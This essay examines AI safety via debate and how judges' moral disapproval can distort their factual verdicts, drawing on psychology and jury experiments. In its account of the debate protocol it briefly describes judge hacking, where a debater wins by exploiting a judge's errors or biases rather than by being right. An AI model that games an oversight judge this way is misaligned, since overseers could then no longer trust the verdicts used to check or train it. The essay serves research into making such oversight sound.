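# Judges mixing factual and moral questions in AI debate

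## How an AI debate reaches a verdict and where the two questions meet

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who have to check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another language model, decides which of them wins. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or as a training signal, rewarding the winner so that later versions of the system argue more like it. Both uses depend on the judge answering the question that the debaters are arguing about, which is harder when a factual question is closely related to a moral one. For example, a judge asked whether some research can be done may vote no because they strongly disapprove of it.

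### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the game in five steps. Both debaters see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and picks a winner. Finally, the debaters receive a zero-sum reward, in which one's gain is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

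The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, when one debater lies its opponent can easily win, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out.

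The case for thinking that a weak judge could supervise strong debaters comes from complexity theory. Replace the human with a fast computer program H, which takes in a statement and returns one bit, true or false. Alone, H can settle only fairly easy questions. Now let one debater, Alice, choose an argument x and the other, Bob, choose a reply y. With perfect play the pair can settle any question q of the form

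∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice has some argument to which Bob has no successful reply. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem has a catch that matters for moral questions. It guarantees that a suitable H exists for each problem, and nobody gets to pick a human judge to that specification. Put a person in H's place who returns "true" only for claims that are both true and acceptable, and by the same formula perfect play answers that combined question instead.

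Recent training runs use the same structure with different details. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), one debater solved a mathematics problem and the other criticised the solution. A weaker language model, which the training left unchanged, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

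Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy to imitate ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates an answer without hearing from an opponent. Its debates also have assigned sides, so one debater always has to defend a false statement, which the 2018 game doesn't require. In both kinds of debate, a debater may win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking.

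### True and useful

The 2018 paper describes the judge's task in two slightly different ways. In one, the judge decides who "gave the most true, useful information". In the other, a sample instruction, the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". Both wordings combine two standards, truth and usefulness. The sample instruction can be read as telling the judge to discard what is false and then pick the most useful of what remains. The other wording leaves room for a judge to trade some truth for some usefulness. Neither specifies what the information should be useful for, so the judge has to decide that. The judge then gives a single verdict covering both standards.

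The paper's examples require both factual and moral judgments. In one, the debaters use a résumé and links to past work to answer the question "Should we interview Eve?" The answer depends on what Eve has done, which is a matter of fact, and on what an employer ought to look for, which is not purely a matter of fact.

The best-known example is about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because "your passport won't arrive in time". Her objection is about feasibility, and Bali may still be the nicer place. Bob answers, also on feasibility, that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and he wins unless Alice has a further reply. A judge needs only some facts about passport offices to follow this exchange, and no particular tastes.

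*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) adds a version that depends on preference. One debater objects that Bali is "way too hot". Bali's temperature is a fact, but whether it is too hot depends on the traveller. The debater for Bali replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold, which is a factual claim about a preference. The debater for Alaska says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, which is partly about climate and partly about taste. The debater for Bali then points out that it is January, so a dispute about taste ends with a fact about the date. In another branch, a debater objects that something costs too much. A judge could take that as a point about feasibility (the traveller doesn't have the money) or preference (the trip isn't worth it), and the debate could continue for some time without anyone noticing which was meant.

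Mixing the two questions does no harm when the debate is about where the traveller should go on vacation, because a good answer has to name a place that is both reachable and likeable. If the question were only whether the traveller can get to Bali by March, a judge who dislikes heat might be a little too ready to believe that the passport will be late. The judge would be told to reward true and useful statements in both debates, but that instruction fits only the first.

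Irving and Askell combined the two questions deliberately. They wanted to teach AI systems what people value, and they argue that values are "entangled with a large number of facts about the world", so nobody building a model can cleanly separate the two. Even a good rule that refers to gender, for instance, will go wrong if the system misidentifies someone's gender. They cite tests by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial classifiers misidentified the gender of 1% of white men but up to 34% of Black women.

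Irving and Askell similarly write that when trainers ask people whether an action or outcome is "better or worse", the answers will have factual and value-laden components. Their examples of "better" statements for an AI to make are that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants, and that many people dislike rain. The first is a plain fact, the second uses the word "good", and the third is a fact about what people value, but all three get the same label. Irving and Askell hope for a partial separation, in which books and the internet supply information about the world and human answers supply the judgement of what is good, but they offer it as an ideal. The proposal therefore combined fact and value from the start, and for a defensible reason.

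Later work has mostly narrowed the judge's task. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the reasoning. Carro and colleagues ask their judges which of two statements is correct. They left out subjective questions because, without a known right answer, they could not have measured whether a debate improved judgement. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The sketch covers only research questions about AI that involve no value judgements, where the institute expects moral and emotional bias to be less common.

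These choices are sensible for an experiment or a first safety argument, but they do not cover all of debate's intended uses. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed. In the original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues remark that one can easily believe it works for telling a cat from a dog in a hidden photograph and still be sceptical that it works for complex moral questions.

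### The running example

A factual question is about what is, was or could be true, so "is it possible?" is a factual question. A moral question is about what is permissible, right or worth doing. A judge mixes the two by letting the answer to one change the answer to the other without a good reason.

If a country bans a line of research, fewer laboratories there will have tried it, so a judge who knows about the ban can reasonably lower the odds that one has succeeded. But the judge's own disapproval of the research is not evidence about whether anyone has succeeded.

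One topic that Carro and colleagues used, embryo models, serves as the example throughout. Embryo models are structures that researchers grow from stem cells and that mimic real embryos. The true statement in the dataset is that scientists are making progress in developing them without sperm or egg. The false statement is that this is considered impossible, so scientists do not look into it. The factual question is whether scientists can make embryo models without sperm or egg, and they can. The moral question is whether they should. It played no part in the experiment, although many people reading such a debate would have a view on it.

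Moral questions can still arise when a debate is limited to checkable statements. Another pair in the same dataset concerns mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. The true statement says experts are seriously concerned that such organisms could cause an ecological disaster. The false one says experts think the risk isn't worth worrying about because nobody has made even mirror proteins. Both are factual claims about what experts think, but a judge could still choose between them by asking how worrying mirror life is. The false statement also shows that factual beliefs can influence value judgments, since it treats the idea that mirror life can't be made as a reason not to care about it.

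### Three ways for a moral view to change a factual verdict

Suppose a judge thinks making embryo models is wrong, reads a debate on whether scientists can make them, and votes "no". At least three things could explain the vote.

In a belief shift, disapproval changes how probable the judge thinks the claim is. For example, the judge finds the stem-cell experiments less convincing than equally good evidence about lab-grown kidney tissue. The closest concept in the original proposal is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion rather than by its logic. Irving and colleagues worry that an honest debater's case may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Belief bias starts from a prior belief rather than a moral objection, so extending it to moral disapproval is an inference, though the same paper asks whether debaters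 can talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments".

In a threshold shift, the judge's probability estimate doesn't change, but the judge demands more evidence before accepting the claim. A judge who would say "yes" about kidney tissue when the claim is probably true wants near certainty before saying "yes" about embryo models, perhaps because a "yes" feels like giving permission.

In question substitution, the judge answers a different question from the one asked. This is easy to do in English because "can" covers both ability and permission. A neighbour who says you can't park there usually means that you aren't allowed to. Similarly, a judge asked whether scientists can make embryo models takes the question to be whether they may, and says no. Irving and Askell report a real case of a misread question with no moral content. In an informal debate about whether two classes of computational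 problem are probably equal, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater as the honest one. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. It starts with a judge who has no moral objection, thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true, and accepts any claim above 50%.

| Judge | Probability given to the claim | Probability needed for "yes" | Question answered | Verdict |
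|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moral influence | 80% | 50% | Can they? | Yes |
| Belief shift | 40% | 50% | Can they? | No |
| Threshold shift | 80% | 95% | Can they? | No |
| Question substitution | 80% | 50% | May they? | No |

Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell the last three judges apart, and a training process that rewards debaters on the verdict alone treats all three the same way. The errors are also unlikely to cancel out if many judges share the same disapproval. In its safety sketch, UK AISI expects random judging errors to average out during training but worries about systematic ones, including those caused by claims that exploit people's biases or emotions.

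The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. Question substitution is probably the easiest to deal with, since somebody can reword the question ("has any laboratory grown one?") or let the judge talk. After their failed debate, Irving and Askell ran another in which a judge could ask questions throughout. Neither step would help a judge who understood the question but didn't believe the evidence.

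Possible remedies for belief shift are better evidence and better judging. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who show less belief bias, and wording instructions around what is known instead of what the judge believes. A majority vote would help little if most judges shared the same objection. Strong feeling may not always make judging worse. Irving and colleagues cite a study by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, a result Irving and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive.

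A threshold shift has different remedies, such as telling judges in advance how sure they need to be, or asking them for a probability and letting whoever uses the verdict set the cut-off. But it isn't obvious that the shift needs correcting. A funding agency, for example, might plan to stop paying for research on donated embryos as soon as it accepts that embryo models can replace them. A mistaken "yes" would do real damage, so the agency has good reason to want more than a bare likelihood before it acts. Its threshold shift rests on a value judgement, but it isn't mixing, because the reason is a good one. A judge in a training run has no such reason, because its "yes" only tells a debater that it argued for the right answer. A rule that stopped values from ever affecting a factual verdict would correct the judge in the training run, but it would also remove the agency's caution.

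## How moral disapproval changes what people judge possible

The clearest evidence that moral disapproval can change what people judge possible comes from psychology experiments that involved neither debates nor AI. Researchers described someone with an everyday problem, listed things that person might do about it, and asked participants which were possible. Participants who had to answer within a second and a half often called immoral acts impossible, while those given time to think seldom did.

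### The 2017 experiments

*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) tests whether people have a default sense of what is possible that they use before reasoning about it. In one of the study's stories, retold in Phillips (2017), Josh is driving to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. He could hail a taxi (ordinary), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport to the airport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transportation (immoral) or trade his car for a ride (irrational). The researchers wrote 144 events of these five kinds. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge each event possible or impossible, and the other half could take as long as they liked.

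*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) compares people who had to judge quickly whether acts were possible with people who had time to reflect. The time limit made no real difference for ordinary acts, which both groups called possible. People with time to reflect rarely called immoral and irrational acts impossible, while people in a hurry did so almost 40% of the time. The effect was stronger for immoral acts than for irrational ones, though most of the hurried answers about immoral acts were still "possible".

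Phillips and Cushman then tried other wordings of the question, including what the person in the story "could", "might" or "may" do, and again made some people answer quickly. Under time pressure, the answers to all these questions moved closer to the answers people gave when asked what the person "ought" to do. If few people thought Josh ought to do something, few hurried people thought he could, might or may do it.

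The last study tested judgements about whether someone was forced to do something, which depend on what else the person could have done. If a driver could only arrive on time by stealing a car, someone who doesn't see theft as an option will judge that the driver was forced to be late. Phillips and Cushman found that judgements of force followed people's quick answers about what was possible rather than their considered ones. This may matter more for debate than the 40% figure, because a judge who would never give a snap answer about what is possible might still exclude immoral options by default when deciding, for instance, whether a company had any alternative to closing a factory.

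Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the speed test as a registered report, in which a journal accepts a study's plan before anyone collects the data. They found the effect again, and it varied with how bad the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. We would expect this if disapproval drives the answers, but worse acts also tend to be rarer, and rarity could explain some of the variation.

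Watkins and Brandt also moved the stories to wartime, when soldiers may kill combatants but not civilians, to see whether different rules would change what people thought possible. The setting did not affect the answers as they had expected. A judge who learns that an act is allowed in its context may therefore still treat it as impossible, though a failed prediction is only weak evidence for this.

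### Children make the error without a time limit

Young children deny that immoral acts are possible even when nobody hurries them. Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, interviewed 80 children aged 3 to 10 and 101 adults. In one story, Melissa doesn't want to go to school because she misses her mother. She might lie to her mother that school is closed, which is immoral, or snap her fingers and make it Saturday, which is impossible. Participants said whether such events could happen in real life, or whether they would be okay to do.

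Children under six said that only 53% of the immoral events could happen. They may have taken "could" to mean "was allowed to", so Shtulman and Phillips ran a second study with new participants and less ambiguous questions. They asked whether an event would require magic, and whether the person who did it could get punished.

| Age group | Immoral events that could happen | Immoral events that would not take magic | Impossible events that are okay to do | Impossible events that would not bring punishment |
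|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children (under 6) | 53% | 75% | 48% | 65% |
| Older children (6 to 10) | 89% | 91% | 52% | 67% |
| Adults | 96% | 96% | 64% | 95% |

The younger children treated 47% of immoral events as impossible in response to the first question, and 25% when the question was about magic. The wording of the first question therefore probably explains some of their denials, but not all.

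The question "Would it take magic?" is also flawed, because a child may think that magic could produce an event without thinking that the event needs it. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked some children aged four to seven whether someone could do a thing in real life, and others whether someone had ever done it. The second question is better because it is hard to mistake for one about permission. The immoral acts were cheating in a game, breaking a plate on purpose, ripping up someone's drawing and tripping someone, all of which most children have seen or done.

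Four-year-olds mostly denied the immoral acts, and children mostly accepted them only from about six and a third years old. Asking "has someone ever" instead of "could someone" made no statistically significant difference for immoral acts, but the result was close (p = 0.055), and the children leaned towards accepting that an immoral act had happened more readily than that it could happen. A misreading of "could" would produce that pattern. In a second experiment, 61 children heard that somebody claimed to have done something and said whether the claim could be true. They split roughly evenly on immoral acts, and their answers matched those of same-aged children in the first experiment who had judged whether the acts could happen.

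Children mostly grow out of this, though not everywhere at the same age. Pabla and colleagues cite a study by Chernyak and others that asked children aged 4 to 11 whether people who usually follow social rules could choose to break them. Older American children said they could, while Nepalese children of all ages often said they could not. The study did not test whether this difference lasts into adulthood, but if some of it does, judges from different places might disagree about a factual question because they learned different things about rules.

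### From "impossible" to "wrong"

The influence also runs the other way in quick answers, where beliefs about what is possible change moral judgements. Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022), in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, wrote 240 acts for 12 stories. In one story, Emily is about to serve a birthday cake to her son's class when she realises that it contains nuts, which one of the children is allergic to. She could lie that the cake is nut-free. She could also discover a nut-free cake in the house, which would be lucky and harm nobody. The researchers asked 584 people one of five moral questions about each act, such as whether it would be morally acceptable or Emily should do it.

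Hurried people were more likely to say that improbable, irrational and physically impossible acts were not permissible. Time pressure made no detectable difference to their view of immoral acts, but it did make them answer the different moral questions more similarly. For immoral acts, the average correlation between answers to the five questions was 0.23 when people took their time and 0.83 when they answered fast. With time, people distinguished between what is acceptable and what one should do.

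Acierno and colleagues also had 192 people judge whether the same acts were possible. Quick moral answers correlated more closely with quick answers about possibility than slow moral answers did. They conclude that the default sense of what is possible limits what people find permissible. But a correlation can't establish which judgement comes first, and both judgements might come from something simpler. Shtulman and Phillips suggest that people of all ages mainly separate normal events from abnormal ones, and work out the kind of abnormality only if pressed.

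Some apparent cases of this reverse influence have a more ordinary explanation. The adults that Shtulman and Phillips interviewed said that only 64% of impossible events were okay to do. When the question was about punishment, adults said that 95% of these events did not deserve it. Shtulman and Phillips think the first group was judging whether the event was a good way to solve a problem, not whether it was physically possible. For example, a girl who snaps her fingers to skip school is avoiding her problem.

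It can be reasonable to draw a moral conclusion from the fact that an act is impossible. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Someone who reasons that Emily has no duty to zap the nuts out of the cake because she can't is applying this principle and isn't mixing the factual and moral questions. But the principle doesn't make an impossible act wrong, and it doesn't justify concluding that an act can't happen because it would be wrong.

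Most people don't seem to accept even the step that the principle allows, from "he can't do it" to "he isn't obligated to do it". In Buckwalter and Turri (2015), *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Walter promises to collect Brown from the airport, but a serious car accident that day leaves him physically unable to go. Participants chose whether Walter was obligated or not obligated, and able or not able, from four combined descriptions, and 80% said he was obligated but unable. When the cause was clinical depression, 88% said the same. In another story, a playground safety worker sees broken glass and is then struck by paralysis or a panic attack. Between 88% and 98% said he still ought to pick it up, or had a duty to. Across the experiments, however, people blamed someone much less for failing to do what they couldn't do.

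Buckwalter and Turri asked people about ability and obligation together because they suspected that asking about only one would bias the answer. This format resembles a split verdict in a debate, where the judge answers the factual and moral questions separately. Adults who weren't rushed had no trouble keeping the two apart, but the story made this easy by stating outright that Walter was unable to go. People were more doubtful when the inability was less visible. Only 32% agreed that a depressed Walter was "literally unable" to go, compared with 100% for an injured Walter, and they also blamed the depressed Walter more. Buckwalter and Turri suspect that stigma about mental illness is the reason.

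What people can imagine also affects what they will accept. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes experiments in which people rated the acceptability of acts such as a passenger demanding that a stewardess move a Muslim passenger to another seat. They first rated such acts at about 5 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. After spending as little as 20 seconds thinking of circumstances that would make the act acceptable, they rated it at about 45 to 50, although they had learned no new facts. However, they were asked to take those imagined circumstances into account in the second rating, so they may have been judging a different act instead of changing their minds about the first.

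### Why hurried people say "impossible"

Phillips thinks people make this error because it is useful. Josh has endless options, and most of the immoral or foolish ones would be bad solutions, so it saves effort to consider only those that are both workable and worth doing. If the bad options never come to mind as real possibilities, the result is close to a belief shift, because the person briefly believes the act can't happen. But unlike the embryo-model judge, that person hasn't weighed any evidence and found it weak.

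Cushman gave the Harvard Gazette (2017) a slightly different account that fits the same data. He said that ordinary people want to be practical about the world, so they call immoral and irrational things impossible and spend their time on the rest. On that account, "impossible" means something like "not worth considering", and the error is a question substitution.

A simpler kind of question substitution would come from the double meaning of "can". Redshaw and Ganea (2022), in *Thinking about possibilities*, note that "may" is also ambiguous, between permission and uncertainty. Perhaps people in a hurry more often pick the wrong sense. Pabla and colleagues see a sign of this confusion even among adults who weren't in a hurry. In Acierno and colleagues' data, people told to deliberate still called immoral acts impossible more than 25% of the time. It is hard to believe that all these answers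 were sincere judgments that acts such as lying about a cake can't be done.

In Shtulman and Phillips's interviews, the corresponding figure for adults was 4%. The studies differ in many ways, but the most notable is that Shtulman and Phillips trained their participants first. They explained that some things in stories can't happen in the real world, had each participant practise on examples such as a boy eating a plate of lightning, and corrected any mistakes. If that practice accounts for even part of the gap, it would be worth spending a few minutes explaining the question to a debate judge. Children's answers count against the ambiguity explanation, because children denied that people had ever cheated or tripped anyone. As Pabla and colleagues say, it is an open question whether hurried adults would deny it too.

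People with only 1.5 seconds to answer may simply make mistakes, which would involve none of the three routes because morality would play no part. But random guessing can't easily explain the 2017 result. If guesses were split evenly between "possible" and "impossible", people would have to guess on about 80% of immoral acts to call 40% of them impossible, and guessing that often on ordinary acts would have led them to call about 40% of those impossible too. People may guess less often about ordinary acts because they are easier to judge, but Acierno and colleagues have a better argument. Guessing should weaken the correlations between answers to different questions, and time pressure strengthened them. A general habit of saying "no" under pressure doesn't explain the result either, because hurried people called physically impossible acts possible slightly more often than others did. Acierno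 and colleagues don't rule out some guessing, so the true effect may be smaller than the raw figures.

None of these experiments tested for a threshold shift. Participants answered yes or no, or in the interviews chose between "sorta" and "very" impossible. Nobody asked them how probable an event was.

### What carries over to a debate

Most of the effect disappeared when participants had time to think instead of a second and a half, and judges in a debate usually have minutes or hours. But time might help judges less when the subject is unfamiliar. Reflection helped the participants because they already knew the answer. Everyone knows that people sneak onto buses, so a moment's thought was enough to correct the first reaction. A judge who has never heard of embryo models has no such knowledge and must rely on what the debaters say. The experiments did not cover this situation, so it is a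 guess that time would help less.

The acts also differ in kind. Josh's options were things a person might do by familiar means, and their immorality didn't affect whether those means would work. "Can scientists make embryo models without sperm or egg?" is a question about whether a technique works. The nearest evidence is a 2013 study by Shtulman and Tong, which Shtulman and Phillips describe. College-educated adults judged whether extraordinary events were possible, such as bringing an extinct species back to life, and whether unusual acts were permissible, such as cleaning a toilet with an American flag. People who accepted more of the events also accepted more of the acts, even after Shtulman and Tong controlled for how easily each person felt disgust. This correlation doesn't show that anyone doubted de-extinction because they disapproved of it.

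Judgements about a policy's consequences are closer to what debaters might argue about than judgements about a stranger's conduct. Redshaw and Ganea summarise work by Epstude and colleagues in which strongly partisan Americans judged claims about what would have happened, for instance if Trump or Biden had not passed a disputed tax cut, more plausible when the claims suited their side. But partisans also hold different factual beliefs about taxes, and those beliefs may give them good reason to find one story more plausible than another.

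The effect may also depend on whose acts the judge is considering. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people use the morally limited way of thinking for themselves and those close to them, but think differently about strangers, because never expecting harm from them would be dangerous. A judge might think about scientists in a distant laboratory in this second way. But Josh was also a stranger to the participants, and they still called his immoral options impossible. A direct test would give unhurried judges equally good evidence for a technique they disapprove of and one they don't, and ask how likely each is to work.

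## How moral disapproval changes findings of fact in jury research

Social psychologists have run experiments that keep the facts of a story fixed, change a detail that bears only on how badly someone behaved, and ask a factual question, such as what caused a car crash or how much danger a child was in. Participants' answers shift with the moral detail, often by a modest amount, even though nobody rushes them. Records of real trials are harder to interpret, but they suggest that jurors' values change verdicts mostly when the evidence is closely balanced.

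### The speeding driver

In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) gave 174 psychology students a story about John, who hit another car at an intersection while driving about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone. Half of the students read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present before his parents saw it. The other half read that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine, which was at the house and so could not have affected his braking. Every version also included something else that could have caused the crash: spilled oil, a branch in front of the stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was" with a single cause. Something John did was named by 43 of the 87 students who read about the present (49%) and 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine (79%).

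The students also rated, from 0 to 10, how much John caused the accident. His average rating was 5.70 in the version with the present and 6.50 in the version with the cocaine, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The moral detail mattered much more when students had to name one cause, probably because a slight leaning is enough to decide a choice between two candidates. A debate judge who has to pick a winner also faces an all-or-nothing choice.

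Another of Alicke's experiments compared how much blame and facts affect judgments of cause. In it, 382 students read a story in which Jack Starn's business partner dies after eating poisoned food at Starn's house. Alicke varied whether Starn poisoned him on purpose, whether the partner would have died without the poison, and whether the poison was strong enough to kill by itself. Students rated four possible causes from 0 to 10, and Alicke subtracted the average of the other three ratings from the rating for the poisoning. The difference was 5.9 points higher when the partner would have lived without the poison, 4.2 points higher when the poison was enough to kill, and only 0.8 points higher when Starn acted on purpose. The partner also had a liver disorder, and students rated his underlying condition as more of a cause of his death when it was alcoholism (5.69) than when it was diabetes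 (5.06). Blame therefore affected the ratings, but the facts about the poison affected them five to seven times as much as Starn's intention did.

Another experiment in the paper provides weaker evidence. In it, 290 students read about Robert, who misses a concert after four mishaps that each delay him by the same amount. One was his own fault, such as getting a speeding ticket, and the rest were bad luck. When asked for three ways he could have made it to the concert, the students mentioned the blameworthy mishap far more often than any other. But they may simply have been giving sensible answers, since Robert could have obeyed the speed limit but could not have prevented roadworks.

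Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control*, proposed that an unfavourable first reaction to a person or an outcome often makes people want to blame someone, and that they then interpret the evidence to support the blame. Most theories of blame at the time assumed that people first work out what someone caused, foresaw and intended, and then decide how much to blame them. In the culpable control model, people may exaggerate how much control the person had, which would be a belief shift, and may also require less evidence, which would be a threshold shift. Alicke's 1992 experiments can't distinguish between these shifts, because he asked the students how far something was a cause, not how sure they were.

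### The chairman who didn't care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found a larger effect with judgments of intention. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who heard this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude and his knowledge of what would happen were the same in both versions.

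This is called the side-effect effect. Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, replicated it in 2018 with thousands of participants. It was one of the strongest effects in the project.

### Whether the death penalty works

Moral views affect judgments of cause and intention, perhaps unsurprisingly, since both are closely tied to blame. More surprisingly, they also affect beliefs about whether a policy works. Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people who face a conflict between principles and consequences often remove it by changing what they believe about the consequences.

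*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes a survey of more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education in high schools. Participants said how wrong each policy was regardless of its results, and then estimated its costs and benefits. On all four issues, the more wrong people thought a policy was, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected. Few people said a policy was wrong but effective, or right but costly.

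The researchers found the same pattern with the footbridge dilemma, an invented case that nobody could have read up on. In it, you can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path. People who thought the push was wrong also thought it was less likely to stop the trolley, and they expected the man to suffer more.

These correlations could arise because people reasonably base their moral views on what they believe about the facts. Someone may oppose the death penalty, for example, because they think it fails to deter crime. To rule this out, Liu and Ditto measured people's views on capital punishment before and after they read an essay arguing either that the death penalty is wrong in itself or that it is right in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed both people's moral views and their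 factual beliefs. Readers of the essay against capital punishment came to think that it was less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people.

This is the clearest example of a belief shift in this literature, because the participants received a moral argument and no new evidence. But they answered the same questions before and after reading a one-sided essay, so guessing what the experimenter was looking for, or wanting to seem consistent, may have influenced their second answers.

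Liu and Ditto found that the link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger among people with more moral conviction, people who considered themselves well informed, and conservatives. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning*, a commentary on their paper, points out that the political difference was modest and that the link was also significant among liberals. It also suggests that careful thinkers may be more prone to the error. Evidence about a policy's effects is usually disputed, and people who are good at handling evidence are also good at finding the part that suits them. The commentary cites the project's earlier work, in which people who understood science better were more divided along cultural lines in how they saw risks.

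If this is right, time to think may not protect a debate judge the way it protected participants in the experiments on possibility. On a disputed question, such as whether executions deter murder, more thought can lead a person toward either answer.

### Children left alone

*No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) reports six studies of how dangerous people think it is to leave a child unattended. According to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), the researchers described five situations to 1,328 people online, from a baby asleep for 15 minutes in a cool car in an underground garage to an eight-year-old reading alone for 45 minutes in a coffee shop. Within each situation, only the reason for the mother's absence varied. Either a car had hit her and briefly knocked her unconscious, or she had left on purpose to work, volunteer for a charity,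 relax or meet a lover.

Participants rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10. They thought children were in more danger when the mother left on purpose than when she had an accident, and in the most danger when she was meeting a lover. The researchers argue that this is backwards, since a parent who plans an absence can leave the child a phone or go over the safety rules. Participants could reasonably have inferred that a mother who leaves a baby to see a lover may be careless in other ways, which might explain part of the difference between the lover and the charity ratings. That inference is a less convincing explanation for why they thought the child was in more danger when the mother left for charity work than when she was hit by a car.

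The answers were also high, with an average of 6.99 and a most common answer of 10, the maximum. It is hard to believe that so many people actually thought a child in these situations faced the greatest danger on the scale. Bet On It's *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*, a blog post about the study, suggests that people who don't know the real risk answer an easier question, about how bad the parent is, and report that answer as a number. If so, the high ratings reflect question substitution rather than a change in what people believed about the risk.

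In a further experiment in the series, the researchers asked participants to rate the mother's conduct as well as the danger. Moral disapproval inflated the estimates of risk even more than before. The researchers had expected less bias, because participants could express their disapproval separately. Their explanation is that the extra question made people think harder about morality. The comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed. Still, the result suggests that asking a debate judge a separate moral question may not keep moral views out of the factual answer.

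In *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023) tested the idea again during the pandemic in a preregistered study. In one of their stories, Joe spends 25 minutes stuck in an elevator with five strangers. Depending on the version, he was on his way to help an elderly neighbour whose air conditioning had failed in dangerous heat, to send a work document, or to buy cocaine. The 841 participants rated his risk of catching COVID-19 "from just this exposure event", a much narrower question than how much danger a child is in.

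Participants rated exposures as riskier when the reason was immoral, but the difference between good and bad reasons was only 0.11 standard deviations. Political views mattered more, since people one standard deviation more conservative than average rated the risks 0.20 standard deviations lower. Contrary to one prediction, the importance of the errand made no significant difference, although its morality did. Thomas, Stanford and Ditto were among the researchers, so this is not an independent replication. Relihan told Science News, in *Moral judgments about an activity's COVID-19 risk can lead people astray*, that small effects could still add up when people see the same kind of moral story repeatedly. A training run that shows thousands of debates to similar judges would also repeat a small bias many times.

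### Biased judgment or ordinary meaning

Alicke and Knobe disagree about whether people in these experiments are making a mistake. Alicke thinks the wish to blame John distorts a judgment that should depend only on the facts. Liu and colleagues likewise treat the side-effect effect as a case of people adjusting their beliefs to support their moral reactions. Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of the ordinary concepts of cause and intention. On that view, someone who says the chairman harmed the environment intentionally is using the word correctly, and the harm is a good reason to use it. That person wouldn't be mixing a factual question with a moral one, because whether the chairman did it intentionally would already be partly a moral question.

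Alicke's own paper contains some support for this. Any accident has many causes, and Alicke, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, notes that people single one out for different purposes. They may want to know what was unusual, what they could control, or whom to blame. A woman may say that parsnips caused her husband's indigestion while his doctor says that his ulcer did, and both are right. A student who names John's speeding as "the primary cause" may have taken the question to be about fault, and may have no false beliefs about the crash.

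Experiments can separate the two accounts by using cases where someone or something breaks a norm but nobody wants to blame it. Hitchcock and Knobe reported one in 2009, about a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at the same time. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch the battery. People tended to say that the other wire caused the short circuit, though both were necessary. A wish to blame can't explain this answer, because people don't want to blame a wire, but a concept of cause that is sensitive to how things are supposed to work can explain it.

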